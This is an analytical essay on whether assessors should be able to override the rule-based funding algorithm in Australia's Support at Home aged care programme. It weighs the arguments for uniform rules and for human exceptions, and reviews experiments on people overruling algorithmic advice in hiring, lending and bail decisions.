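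EconoTimes reports that the department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its own narrower escalation process for complex cases. Governments generally say "noted" when they don't want to commit to a recommendation. The department argues that standardisation shares out limited funding consistently. That is a reason to have a common rule, but it doesn't address the Ombudsman's narrower concern about someone whose result a clinician judges inappropriate.

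The government has also announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priority, and expects to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The review could compare the algorithm's funding levels with the judgement of clinicians who have seen the people concerned, which the Ombudsman did not do. If it covers only the design of the formula, the error rate will still be unknown.

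### The Senate committee's recommendation

At a Senate hearing in the autumn, David Pocock had asked officials what assessors were for if they couldn't override the algorithm and their written observations didn't count towards the result. According to The Medical Republic's summary, the officials answered that assessors were there to run the tool.

A wider Senate inquiry into Support at Home began on 4 November 2025, three days after the programme started. Its nine terms of reference, set out in the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program*, include access to services, co-payments, prices, financial hardship and the effects on hospitals. None mentions the IAT or override, but the algorithm came up under access to services.

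The committee nevertheless recommended that clinicians be able to override the assessment algorithms and called for a review of what older people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026), published on 26 November. Its position is closer to that of the Inspector-General, who would give the power to clinical assessors, than to that of the Ombudsman, who would give it to delegates. Either version would leave out the non-clinical assessors who carry out many of the simpler home support assessments. If one of them thought that a person placed in the entry-level scheme needed level 1, someone with clinical training would have to look at the case before anyone could change the result.

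## The case for applying the rule uniformly

The Ombudsman, the Inspector-General and the Senate committee all want someone to have the power to change a result. There are five serious arguments against giving anyone that power, and each is independent of the others. For example, a person could agree that a fixed budget is a reason to be strict about exceptions and still doubt that the formula is more accurate than a good nurse.

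### Equal money for equal needs

Frank, another invented applicant, has the same needs as Joan and lives a few suburbs away. The algorithm puts both on level 3. Joan's assessor thinks this is too low and raises her to level 4, while Frank's assessor accepts the result. Joan now gets about $7,700 a year more than Frank, only because they were given different assessors. Frank will probably never find out, so he can't complain.

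Writing about government agencies in general, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm* that algorithms prevent unequal treatment to the extent that they eliminate "noise", his term for unwanted variation between people's judgements.

A theory of Jerry Mashaw's, a Yale law professor, helps to explain why the two sides in Australia fail to address each other's arguments. In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of disability benefits in the United States, Mashaw distinguished three ideas of what makes a benefits system just. Under "bureaucratic rationality", a just agency carries out the programme's rules accurately, consistently and at a reasonable cost. Under "professional treatment", it gives each person the help that an expert thinks they need. Under "moral judgment", it gives people a fair hearing about what they deserve. Mashaw found all three attractive,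 but thought that a system built on one tends to drive out the others. The US disability programmes, like Support at Home, came to rely on fixed rules, and *Overcoming Gridlock*, a law journal article about those programmes, links their "grid" of rules to Mashaw's first model.

Home Care Packages, in which a delegate weighed up five domains, were closer to the professional treatment model. Support at Home follows the bureaucratic rationality model almost entirely. A nurse who objects that the algorithm ignores her clinical judgement is applying the standard of professional treatment to a bureaucratic system, and telling her that the results are consistent doesn't answer her objection.

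The best reply to the equal treatment argument accepts that people with the same needs should get the same money. It follows that people with different needs should get different amounts, and a rule can fail at that too. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* makes this point when it says that "consistency is not fairness". Suppose Frank is going blind and the scored questions don't pick up how much this affects him. He and Joan get the same score and the same budget, although he needs more help.

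The rule also can't remove differences in how assessors record the same needs. The department has attributed wrong results to what assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. If the department is right, some of the old variation between assessors remains in how they complete the questionnaire.

The department could measure how much assessors differ. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote *Noise* with Olivier Sibony and Sunstein, recommends a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to many of its staff and compares their answers. Nobody has to know the right answer. Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* gives the example of an insurance company whose executives expected its underwriters to differ by about 10%, but they differed by about 55%. The 2022 trial, in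 which assessors interviewed actors, would have suited such an audit. If fifty assessors interviewed the same actor and the algorithm's results for her ranged from level 2 to level 6, the claim of equal treatment would be hard to defend.

### A fixed budget and a queue

The money for a higher level has to come from somewhere. For 2025–26 the government used a formula to work out how many home care places it could release. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, set it out in the *Aged Care (Places Available for Allocation to Individuals 2025-2026) Determination 2025*. For ongoing care it comes to roughly this:

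places available = money not yet committed ÷ average cost of a place for the rest of the year

Once Joan has a place, raising her level increases both the money already committed and the average cost of a place, which leaves fewer places for other people. Three increases the size of Joan's would cost slightly more than an entire level 3 budget. If the department forecast that spending would exceed the year's appropriation, every new ongoing place became an interim one, which starts a person on only part of their funding.

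Joan's assessor has met her and can see what another $7,700 would do for her, but will never meet the person who would wait longer as a result. The assessor loses nothing by being generous, so one might expect overrides to raise funding much more often than they lower it.

This is a good reason to monitor the total cost of overrides, but a poor way to judge who has the right level, because any money the algorithm gives people beyond what they need also lengthens the queue. If Joan really needs level 4, leaving her on level 3 shortens the queue only by underfunding her, and by the same reasoning the government could shorten it further by underfunding everyone.

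The trade-off also had a limit in 2025–26, because the Aged Care Act guaranteed at least 83,000 places even if the formula produced fewer. Once that minimum applied, at least part of the money for higher levels would have come from the federal budget rather than from places for people waiting.

### Who would get the exceptions

Suppose Joan's daughter is a nurse. She sits in on the interview, knows which details matter, and rings the assessor the next day to say that level 3 can't be right. Frank has no family and plays down his falls. If assessors can override the result, Joan is more likely than Frank to get an increase, although her needs are no greater. Her provider, which would earn more, might also press for an increase.

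Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how Dutch officials once had great freedom to decide who got a student grant and how much it was worth. The officials knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. After computers took over the decisions, an official's impression of a student no longer affected the grant.

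These officials were acting on their own prejudices rather than giving in to pushy families, but both cases have the same weakness. When an outcome depends on an official's impression of someone, people who make a good impression do better.

A ban on overrides removes only one of the ways advocacy can affect funding. Joan's daughter can still speak up during the interview when her mother understates her difficulties, which changes the answers and perhaps the funding level. She can also ask for a reconsideration and go to the tribunal. Frank will do none of these things. Organised groups can also get the rule itself changed, as happened with motor neurone disease.

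An override might help Frank more than Joan if the assessor could start it without waiting for anyone to ask. Frank won't challenge his level, but an assessor who has watched him try to get out of a chair could start an override for him. That would depend on whether assessors respond mainly to what they see or to whoever rings them afterwards. The argument from unequal advocacy is therefore much stronger against exceptions that people have to request than against exceptions that assessors must consider in every case.

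### A rule that people can read and change

Joan's family can look up the grid in section 81-10, see that a score of 35 for functional independence limits a person to level 1, and argue that this boundary is in the wrong place. If they persuade the government to move it, the correction applies to everyone in the same position. Thousands of individual overrides would be much harder to challenge, because the reasons for each would be in a private file. Overrides might also reduce the pressure to fix a bad rule, because the people most able to complain about it would already have their exceptions.

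The economics of law offers some support for applying the rule uniformly. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule in advance, as with a speed limit of 60 kilometres an hour. They leave the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, to be decided when a case comes up. A rule usually takes more work to write, but lawmakers do that work once, whereas someone has to interpret a standard every time they apply it. Rules therefore tend to be worth the extra work when there are many similar cases, and assessors complete about 200,000 aged care assessments a year.

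Kaplow also separates the choice between a rule and a standard from how detailed the law is. A rule can contain any number of distinctions, so an unusual circumstance isn't automatically a reason for discretion. The government could add a line to the grid for people who are losing their sight, just as it added one for motor neurone disease to the priority points. But someone has to think of the circumstance first, and the people whose cases reveal a gap in the rule remain subject to it until the law changes.

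Correcting the algorithm can take a long time. In June 2026 officials told Senate Estimates that the government would spend $18.1 million reviewing and refining it, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. The independent review is not due to report until 2027, so an 83-year-old who got an unsuitable level in November 2025 could wait well over a year for a correction.

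Bovens and Zouridis identified a deeper problem with the claim of democratic control more than twenty years before Support at Home. They argue that in a "system-level bureaucracy", an agency that decides cases automatically, discretion moves from the officials who meet the public to the people who design the system. The designers have to turn the words of the law into definitions and calculations, and their choices affect every case. The Dutch student finance software, for example, contained an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that a court later rejected.

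The Support at Home Rules leave out the weights behind the compounding factors, and setting those weights is a choice of this kind. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* calls the same problem in American agencies "invisible policymaking", because software design can settle outcomes without the public notice and comment that US law requires for a rule. The argument from democratic control works well for the published grid but is weak for the compounding factors unless outsiders can reproduce the results. It doesn't extend to the supply of places, since Parliament cannot disallow the minister's method for calculating them.

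### Formulas against experts

In studies comparing the two, statistical formulas have usually judged cases at least as well as clinicians, though many people assume that an experienced clinician who has met the person will do better. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies, and in every one the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, extended the comparison to 136 studies of matters such as diagnosis, parole and success in training. They counted one method as better only if the gap was big enough to matter, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The formula did better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians did better in 8.

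In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used, and more. Their experience made little or no difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a fuller analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

One of the older studies tested a method much like the IAT. In 1941 Wittman added up ratings of 30 features of patients with schizophrenia to predict how they would respond to electroshock therapy. Some ratings were highly impressionistic, and Wittman chose the weights by judgement from earlier research. The total correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, against 52% for the psychiatric staff, and 85% of those who didn't improve, against 49%. This suggests that people can be good at observing a patient but bad at combining their observations. Support at Home also has assessors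 record their observations and a formula combine them.

But Wittman could find out which patients recovered. Researchers can check forecasts of parole violations or college grades in the same way, and they can do so for bail, where an algorithm that learned from past cases outperformed judges. Sunstein's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reports that the strictest judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing fewer than half as many people. Nobody can check Joan's level this way. The research is a reason to doubt that an assessor's overall impression beats a good formula, but it can't show that this formula is good.

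A formula can have faults and still make smaller errors than people do, however. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, explain this with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team's shots land close together but off to one side of the target, which is bias. If another team's shots scatter all around the bull's-eye, that is noise. Both teams miss, and a standard equation adds up the two kinds of error:

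mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. The example below applies the equation to Support at Home, using invented figures and assuming that each person has a correct level. Noise is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their spread.

| Who or what sets the level | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
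|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors using their own judgement | 0 | 1 level | 1.00 |
| A rule, if assessors all record the same answers | 0.6 of a level too low | 0 | 0.36 |
| The same rule, if assessors' answers vary | 0.6 of a level too low | 0.5 of a level | 0.61 |

In this example, the assessors get the level right on average and the rule consistently sets it too low. The rule still has the smaller error, even after variation in the assessors' answers adds 0.25 to its error score. With that much variation, the rule would be more accurate than these assessors until its bias reached about 0.87 of a level. But if the assessors' spread were 0.7 of a level instead of 1, their error score would be 0.49, which is lower than the rule's. Nobody appears to have measured any of these quantities for Support at Home, so the equation shows only that the rule could be more accurate.

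An average error also doesn't show who bears it. Suppose another rule puts everyone with dementia, one person in ten, two levels too low, and everyone else at the right level. Its mean squared error is 0.4, far better than the assessors' 1.0. For people with dementia, though, it is 4.0, and they would be much better off with the assessors. An assessor's mistake is partly bad luck that a second assessor might not repeat, whereas this rule would put a person with dementia two levels too low every time.

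### Whether these arguments require a ban

Officials can override the algorithm and still treat people equally, as long as Frank gets an exception whenever the reason for Joan's also applies to him. Written grounds for exceptions would help, particularly if a small team applied them to everyone. Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards applies to these grounds as well. "The person is registered blind" is close to a rule, and two officials will usually agree on whether it applies. "Clinically inappropriate" is a standard, and would bring back some of the variation that the algorithm was meant to remove.

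Kahneman thought that an organisation could reduce noise without abolishing human judgement. He told Nesterak that when a case is too complex for a simple rule, people should break the decision into parts, judge each part separately on the facts, and only then form an overall view. An official considering an exception could do the same. Bovens and Zouridis believed that computers had almost perfected the application of the law, but they still wanted hardship clauses for people whose circumstances don't fit the algorithm. They had seen the lack of such a clause affect Dutch drivers. A prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but under the automated system the law no longer allowed it.

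Publishing the grounds for exceptions would keep most of the predictability of a published rule, and a fixed budget requires only a limit on the cost of exceptions. The government seems to accept that a common rule can have exceptions. In July 2026 it announced plans to change the law so that a human could intervene when a result was "clearly incorrect", according to the providers' association Ageing Australia.

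Accuracy is the argument that could justify a complete ban on overrides. Grove and Meehl criticised clinicians who said they used both the formula and their own judgement, because when the two disagree, one has to prevail. They also looked for a field in which clinicians reliably did better than the formula and didn't find one. If the same were true of aged care, assessors who overrode the algorithm would, on average, make people's levels less accurate.

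Their studies compared clinicians and formulas across whole sets of cases, but an assessor would override only some. A nurse who did worse than the algorithm on a hundred ordinary applicants could still be right about the few whose results greatly surprised her, though she could also be wrong about them if she was moved by sympathy rather than by something the questions had missed. A ban on overrides makes sense only if such mistakes would outweigh the corrections no matter how the permitted grounds were restricted.

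## The case for letting a person depart from the rule

Some critics of the ban on overrides have designed funding formulas themselves. Kathy Eagar, a health services researcher, led the design of the classification that sets funding for nursing home residents. In *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, published in Pearls and Irritations, she and Paul Sadler, a former head of aged care industry associations, argue that the government has not made the case for trusting an algorithm over specialist assessors. They also dispute that the money left unspent under Home Care Packages shows that assessors were too generous. The unspent money averaged about $14,000 for each of 293,000 people, many of whom had good reasons for holding that much, such as saving for extra help after a hospital stay or being unable to find a worker to hire. They accept that some people needed less than they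 got, but say there is no evidence of how many.

If they are right, the government has less reason to distrust assessors. But assessors may still choose levels badly, so the case for an override needs other arguments.

### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

The oldest argument comes from Aristotle, who observes in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are written in general terms and get some cases wrong. In those cases, he says, a judge should decide as the legislator would have done if he had known about the case. Aristotle calls this equity, "a correction of law where it is defective owing to its universality".

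Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. The rule is too broad because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and too narrow because it doesn't cover bears or pigs. A manager who let in the guide dog and turned away the pig would serve the rule's purpose better than one who followed its wording. But a manager who did this every time would be treating the rule as a rule of thumb. Schauer argues, at greater length in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), that people are following a rule only if they give it some weight even where it fits its purpose badly.

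The funding grid can go wrong in the same way. One row assigns a well-supported person to the entry-level scheme, which may suit a man whose healthy daughter lives next door, but not one whose wife is worn out from looking after him.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, often cited in this debate, offers less support for an override than Aristotle does. Hart argues in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that law has to work mainly through general standards, because nobody could give every person separate directions. But general words have unclear edges, a problem he calls "open texture". Fuller's *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) quotes Hart's example of a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars.

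Assessors already use judgement where the rule is unclear, such as when they decide whether a neighbour's help "meets" Joan's need for shopping. The needs met score of 28 that comes later is clear. Fuller's reply to Hart is closer to the argument for an override. He imagined local people who wanted to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it would be odd to say that the ban on vehicles was meant to keep it out. Fuller concluded, according to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), that a rule's language alone could never determine a legal outcome. A supporter of overrides doesn't have to go that far, and can accept that the grid clearly puts Joan on level 3 while thinking that level 3 is wrong for her.

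Schauer objects that this argument compares the rule with a perfect decision-maker. An official who can set a rule aside whenever it seems unjust will sometimes be wrong about what is just. When a rule gives bad results in some cases, exceptions would be worth making if somebody could identify those cases.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, who found that formulas usually predict at least as well as clinicians, also described a case where a formula shouldn't be trusted. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because so few people have one on any given night that including them would hardly improve its accuracy. Its prediction is therefore useless for this professor, even if the formula is excellent overall.

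A similar case in aged care might be a woman with failing sight who manages only because she knows her house, but who must leave next month because her landlord is selling it. If no scored question covers the move, she would be scored as fairly independent, and only the assessor's notes would show that she is about to lose that independence. If the department told her to ask for a reassessment after the move, she would have to wait for an assessor again while living in an unfamiliar house.

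*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests that a human might need the power to override an algorithm in two situations: when the data contain errors, and when unusual facts about a case make the result unreliable. Support at Home already handles data errors by correcting the inputs. Some of the most persuasive stories about human intervention are about bad data. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, an article mainly about machine learning, discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. In Australia, a delegate could send such a case back to the assessor without needing the power to override the algorithm.

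The broken leg is also more informative than most facts an assessor might notice. Once we know about it, we know both that the formula is wrong and what the right answer is, since the professor will stay at home. The woman's failing sight suggests that level 3 is too low, but an assessor can't tell from it whether she should be on level 4 or level 6. Two assessors could agree that she is an exception and still give her very different budgets. People may also mistake a hunch for a broken leg, and experiments can test whether they do.

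Huq also raises a legal difficulty: when lawmakers choose a fixed rule, they also choose which facts count, so a new fact about the applicant is irrelevant however striking it is. This accurately describes section 81-10, but it can't settle whether Parliament should change the section, because the argument for an override is that some of the excluded facts ought to count. Huq's better point is that if a missing fact matters often, the designers should add it to the formula. The override would then cover only facts too rare or too varied to justify adding a question.

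### Considering the person

Everyone with Joan's scores gets level 3. Asking more questions would divide them into smaller groups, but the algorithm would still treat each person as a member of a group. Many people feel that the state owes Joan a decision about her as an individual. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it.

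Human judgement also relies on generalisation. An experienced nurse expects Joan to fall because she has seen people like Joan fall. But the nurse, unlike the algorithm, can decide after meeting Joan that something nobody thought to ask about is important. The nurse still judges Joan partly by comparison with other people, but this ability is enough to give a human a useful role.

Binns also argues that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that officials may apply their judgement unevenly, giving some people a careful individual decision and others the standard result. Frank, who has the same needs as Joan but no family to speak for him, could easily get the standard result.

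Another version of the argument is that dignity requires letting Joan explain herself to a person, even if the result stays the same. Support at Home partly satisfies this, because an assessor interviews her, but the assessor can't act on anything the scored questions leave out. Huq doubts that human decisions are generally more dignified, because an applicant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger judge her failings in a few minutes and may prefer an impersonal calculation. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the right in European data protection law and concludes that it has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity. He would prefer the law to support human agency in other ways rather than rely on putting a human in the process.

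People who work in public services often make a more practical argument. Laura Davy, a public policy researcher writing in Healthed, draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, social workers and other front-line staff. Lipsky saw discretion as a defining feature of these jobs, because rules are incomplete, resources are short and clients differ. Davy concludes that without discretion assessors can respond only to what the tool allows, and reports that they feel "handcuffed".

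Lipsky also described discretion used badly, by overstretched workers who rationed their help and favoured the clients most likely to succeed. But his work suggests that discretion is hard to remove, which is a problem for the ban. An assessor who thinks level 3 is too low, and knows where the cut-offs are, could record the neighbour's help as slightly less adequate and get level 4. An open override with written reasons would at least let the department see what she had done and why. Assessors could still adjust their answers, but honest ones would have an alternative.

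### Someone to answer for the result

If Joan asks why she is on level 3, an official can tell her that she scored 25 and 28. That explains how the system reached the result, but not why about $22,000 a year is enough for her. Nobody involved had to believe that it was. The assessor recorded the answers, the delegate signed a decision she couldn't change, and the designers never met Joan. Davy mentions the danger of "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a decision by attributing it to an algorithm.

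Huq replies that automated decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they designed the system. Reasons fixed in advance also protect applicants, because an official can't invent them afterwards to justify a dislike of someone. This is a good defence of the published grid, though a weaker one of the compounding factors. But it shifts accountability to the minister, who can answer to Parliament for where the boundaries lie but can't say whether the result suits Joan.

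If a delegate had the power to override a result, she could be asked why she let it stand, and it would be fair to blame her for a careless answer. But she may still have given the case little thought. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), published on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes a plan in Nevada to draft rulings on unemployment benefits with generative AI, a very different technology from the IAT. A human referee would sign or revise each ruling, and the aim was to cut the time from three hours to five minutes. A signature after five minutes' reading adds little accountability. More promisingly, the agency would investigate whenever the referee disagreed with the machine. If the Australian department did that, each override would also test the rule.

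The accountability argument doesn't require the assessor to have the final say. ICT&health's *Australia's aged care algorithm tests human oversight* reports that assessors have struggled to reconcile some results with their professional responsibilities. It argues that oversight means little if someone can see a problem but has no defined way to correct, escalate or suspend the decision. Letting a nurse refer Joan's case to an official who could change the decision would meet that requirement, provided the official gave a reasoned answer.

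### Harm that a later correction cannot undo

About 800 people had formally requested reviews of their assessments by late March 2026, according to Davy. A successful review can increase Joan's budget from then on, but it can't undo a broken hip, and the extra money may be no use to her if she has already sold her home and moved into residential care. Faster reviews wouldn't help people whom the rule fits badly, because reviewers must apply the same grid. These limits are a strong reason to let someone depart from the rule before the harm happens.

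However, an override might not get Joan help any sooner, because she would still have to wait for a place. If her need is urgent, a better priority category could do more for her than a higher level. The people behind her in the queue are frail too, and if her increase delays their care, one of them may fall instead. So the risk of irreversible harm justifies an override only when Joan's risk is clearly greater than that of the people who would wait longer. It also justifies a power only to raise funding, not to lower it, because leaving someone on too high a level for a few months is unlikely to injure them.

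### When overrides reduce errors

Huq considers accuracy, participation, reasons and the wider effects on society, and finds that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal more broadly, as a right to better decisions whether humans or machines make them. By that standard, an override is worth having if it improves decisions overall.

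Suppose the algorithm produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong and 900 are right. Assessors with a power to override will correct some of the wrong results and spoil some of the right ones. All the figures here are invented:

| Assessors' overrides | Wrong results corrected | Right results spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Broad power, fairly good judgement | 60 | 45 | 85 |
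| Broad power, worse judgement | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Narrow power, used rarely | 20 | 5 | 85 |

Overrides reduce the number of errors when assessors correct more results than they spoil. As a formula, where each quantity is a share between 0 and 1:

share of results that are wrong × share of those corrected > share of results that are right × share of those spoiled

If 100 of 1,000 results are wrong and assessors correct 60 of them, they can spoil up to 59 of the 900 right results, about 6.6%, and still reduce the total number of errors. If only 20 results were wrong, correcting the same share would fix 12, and assessors could spoil at most 11 of the 980 right results, about 1.1%. The more accurate the algorithm is, the more careful assessors have to be about when to overrule it. Without an error rate for Support at Home, nobody can say how careful its assessors need to be.

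In the table, the narrow power leaves as many errors as the broad one when assessors have fairly good judgement. It involves 25 changes instead of 105, which would mean less variation between assessors and less work. But it leaves 80 people with their original wrong result, whereas the broad power leaves 40 and creates 45 new errors for other people.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, and they may not be. In the third case, where errors rise to 130, suppose all 60 corrected results had been too low and all 90 spoiled results end up too high. If a wrongly low result does twice as much harm as a wrongly high one, the overrides remove 120 units of harm and add 90, so people are better off despite the extra errors. The overrides break even if a wrongly low result does one and a half times as much harm as a wrongly high one.

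Wrongly high results can also harm people, though the harm is harder to see. If each of the 90 people moved from level 3 to level 4 by mistake, the increases would cost about $693,000 a year, enough to support 31 people on level 3. If that money came from places for people in the queue, 31 of them would get too little support. Anyone who claims that wrongly low results are worse has to count those people.

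Schauer makes a similar calculation about judges, asking whether it can be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. He also draws an awkward conclusion about authority. An assessor who sincerely believes that Joan needs level 4 may be right to want to give it to her. But the department has to choose a procedure for all cases, and it may be equally right to stop the assessor if it expects assessors in that position to be wrong more often than the rule.

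### An exception or a fresh decision

Schauer distinguishes between ways of using a rule that fall between following it blindly and ignoring it. Officials can give a rule presumptive force, following it unless there is a strong reason not to, without deciding for themselves how much weight it deserves. Or they can make the best decision they can in each case, counting the value of having a rule as one consideration among many. A power to depart from the algorithm only in exceptional cases gives its result presumptive force. Full discretion, in which the result is only advice, allows officials at least to weigh it alongside other considerations.

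Most of the arguments for an override support only a power to depart from the rule in exceptional cases. Aristotle assumes that the law gets ordinary cases right. The broken-leg example is persuasive because a broken leg is rare and decisive, so it would not justify a nurse overriding the result in every third house. The risk of irreversible harm applies to people in serious danger. Accountability requires someone who can act when a result looks wrong, but it does not require that person to reassess every case from scratch.

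Individual justice, if we take it literally, supports discretion in every case, because everyone is entitled to a decision on their own merits, including people with ordinary needs. Eagar and Sadler's preference for expert judgement over the algorithm also supports full discretion. Those who want it have to show that clinicians would choose better funding levels in general, despite the research that favours formulas. Eagar and Sadler could fairly answer that nobody has shown this particular formula to be a good one.

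Much of the evidence that Huq uses against human review also concerns broad discretion. His closest example to Support at Home is the US federal sentencing guidelines, a simple set of rules that involved no machine learning. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that the guidelines no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is a serious warning about turning a rule into advice, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened if judges could have departed from the guidelines only on a short list of written grounds.

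Huq is sceptical of narrow powers too. He considers a right of review only for people who narrowly missed a cut-off, and expects that wealth and education would determine who used it. That is less of a worry if assessors must consider an exception for everybody, but he also thinks reviewers would struggle to tell deserving applicants from others.

Eagar and Sadler report that the minister, Sam Rae, said restoring clinical assessors' decision-making could cost $6 billion to $11 billion and lengthen waits by around five months, a claim they call unsubstantiated. Even if the government's estimate is sound, it is for giving the decision back to assessors, and a power limited to exceptional cases could cost much less.

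## Experiments on people who can overrule an algorithm

Researchers have run many experiments in which people could depart from an algorithm's advice. The researchers usually knew the right answer, so they could tell whether people's final decisions improved on that advice. Nobody has tested this for Support at Home. Most of the algorithms in these experiments learned from data, and nearly all made predictions. The aged care algorithm applies fixed rules and makes no prediction, so the experiments are more useful for understanding people than for judging how accurate a formula is likely to be.

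### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

One of the largest experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public play applicants. Each applicant added up sets of numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job, and decided how much of a loan to repay after it had tripled in value. The researchers then trained machine-learning models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they gave men and Germans better grades. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

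Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if the people they chose performed well. About a third received no advice, a third saw the generic model's grades and a third saw the fair model's. The table gives the average performance of the applicants they chose, and of those they would have chosen by always following the model.

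| Advice | Loan repaid, chosen applicants | Loan repaid, if they had followed the model | Sums done, chosen applicants | Sums done, if they had followed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without advice, the professionals did no better than chance. Advice didn't help, mainly because they hardly used it. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The gap between the professionals and the models may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers tested the models on the same applicants used to train them.

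The experiment was mainly about discrimination. Without AI support, the professionals slightly favoured women and Germans. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the preference for women disappeared with the fair model and became discrimination against women with the generic one. In their full report, they state the second result less strongly and find a bias against women only among the male professionals. The generic model also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.

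In its summary of the research, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim follows from the results. But the researchers measured discrimination by comparing people who had a model's advice with people who had none, whereas in the Australian dispute the alternative to an override is the algorithm deciding alone. The generic models strongly favoured men, and the professionals ignored the models' advice nearly half the time, so they probably reduced the bias without removing it.

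*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares an algorithm's recommendations of job candidates with the shortlists recruiters made from them, scoring each for gender fairness (higher is fairer). The algorithm's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own. After recruiters chose whom to pursue, the score rose to 0.791, close to the 0.813 for candidates recruiters found through their own searches. Recruiters who used both methods produced the fairest lists. Recruiters with the final say therefore improved on the algorithm's gender fairness, although a fairer list doesn't necessarily contain better candidates.

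The European professionals also had little insight into how they used the algorithm. The researchers had told them which model they had, but those with the fair model rated it no fairer than the others rated the generic one. How much the professionals said they relied on the advice was unrelated to how often they took it. If Australian assessors could override the algorithm, the department would therefore learn more from records of their changes than from asking them how they decide.

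### A bail formula in Wisconsin

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested something closer to the Australian algorithm. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about an arrested person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A second fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation to either demand cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return, but the judge makes the decision. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed about 1,900 cases. The judge saw the recommendation in roughly half of them.

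The judge's decision differed from the formula's recommendation in 30% of cases where the judge hadn't seen the recommendation, and in about 25% of cases where the judge had. The formula's recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision in roughly 70% of disagreements.

To tell whether the judge or the algorithm was right, the researchers needed to know how each person would have behaved if released without bail. They could observe this only for people the judge did release without bail. Randomly assigning which cases came with a recommendation partly solved this problem, because the groups with and without one should contain the same share of people who would have behaved well. If the judge released fewer of those people without bail in one group, the judge must have imposed needless bail on more of them.

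Seeing the recommendation made no difference to the judge's error rate. The formula alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. Most of the extra errors were recommendations of cash bail for people who would not have missed court or committed a new crime.

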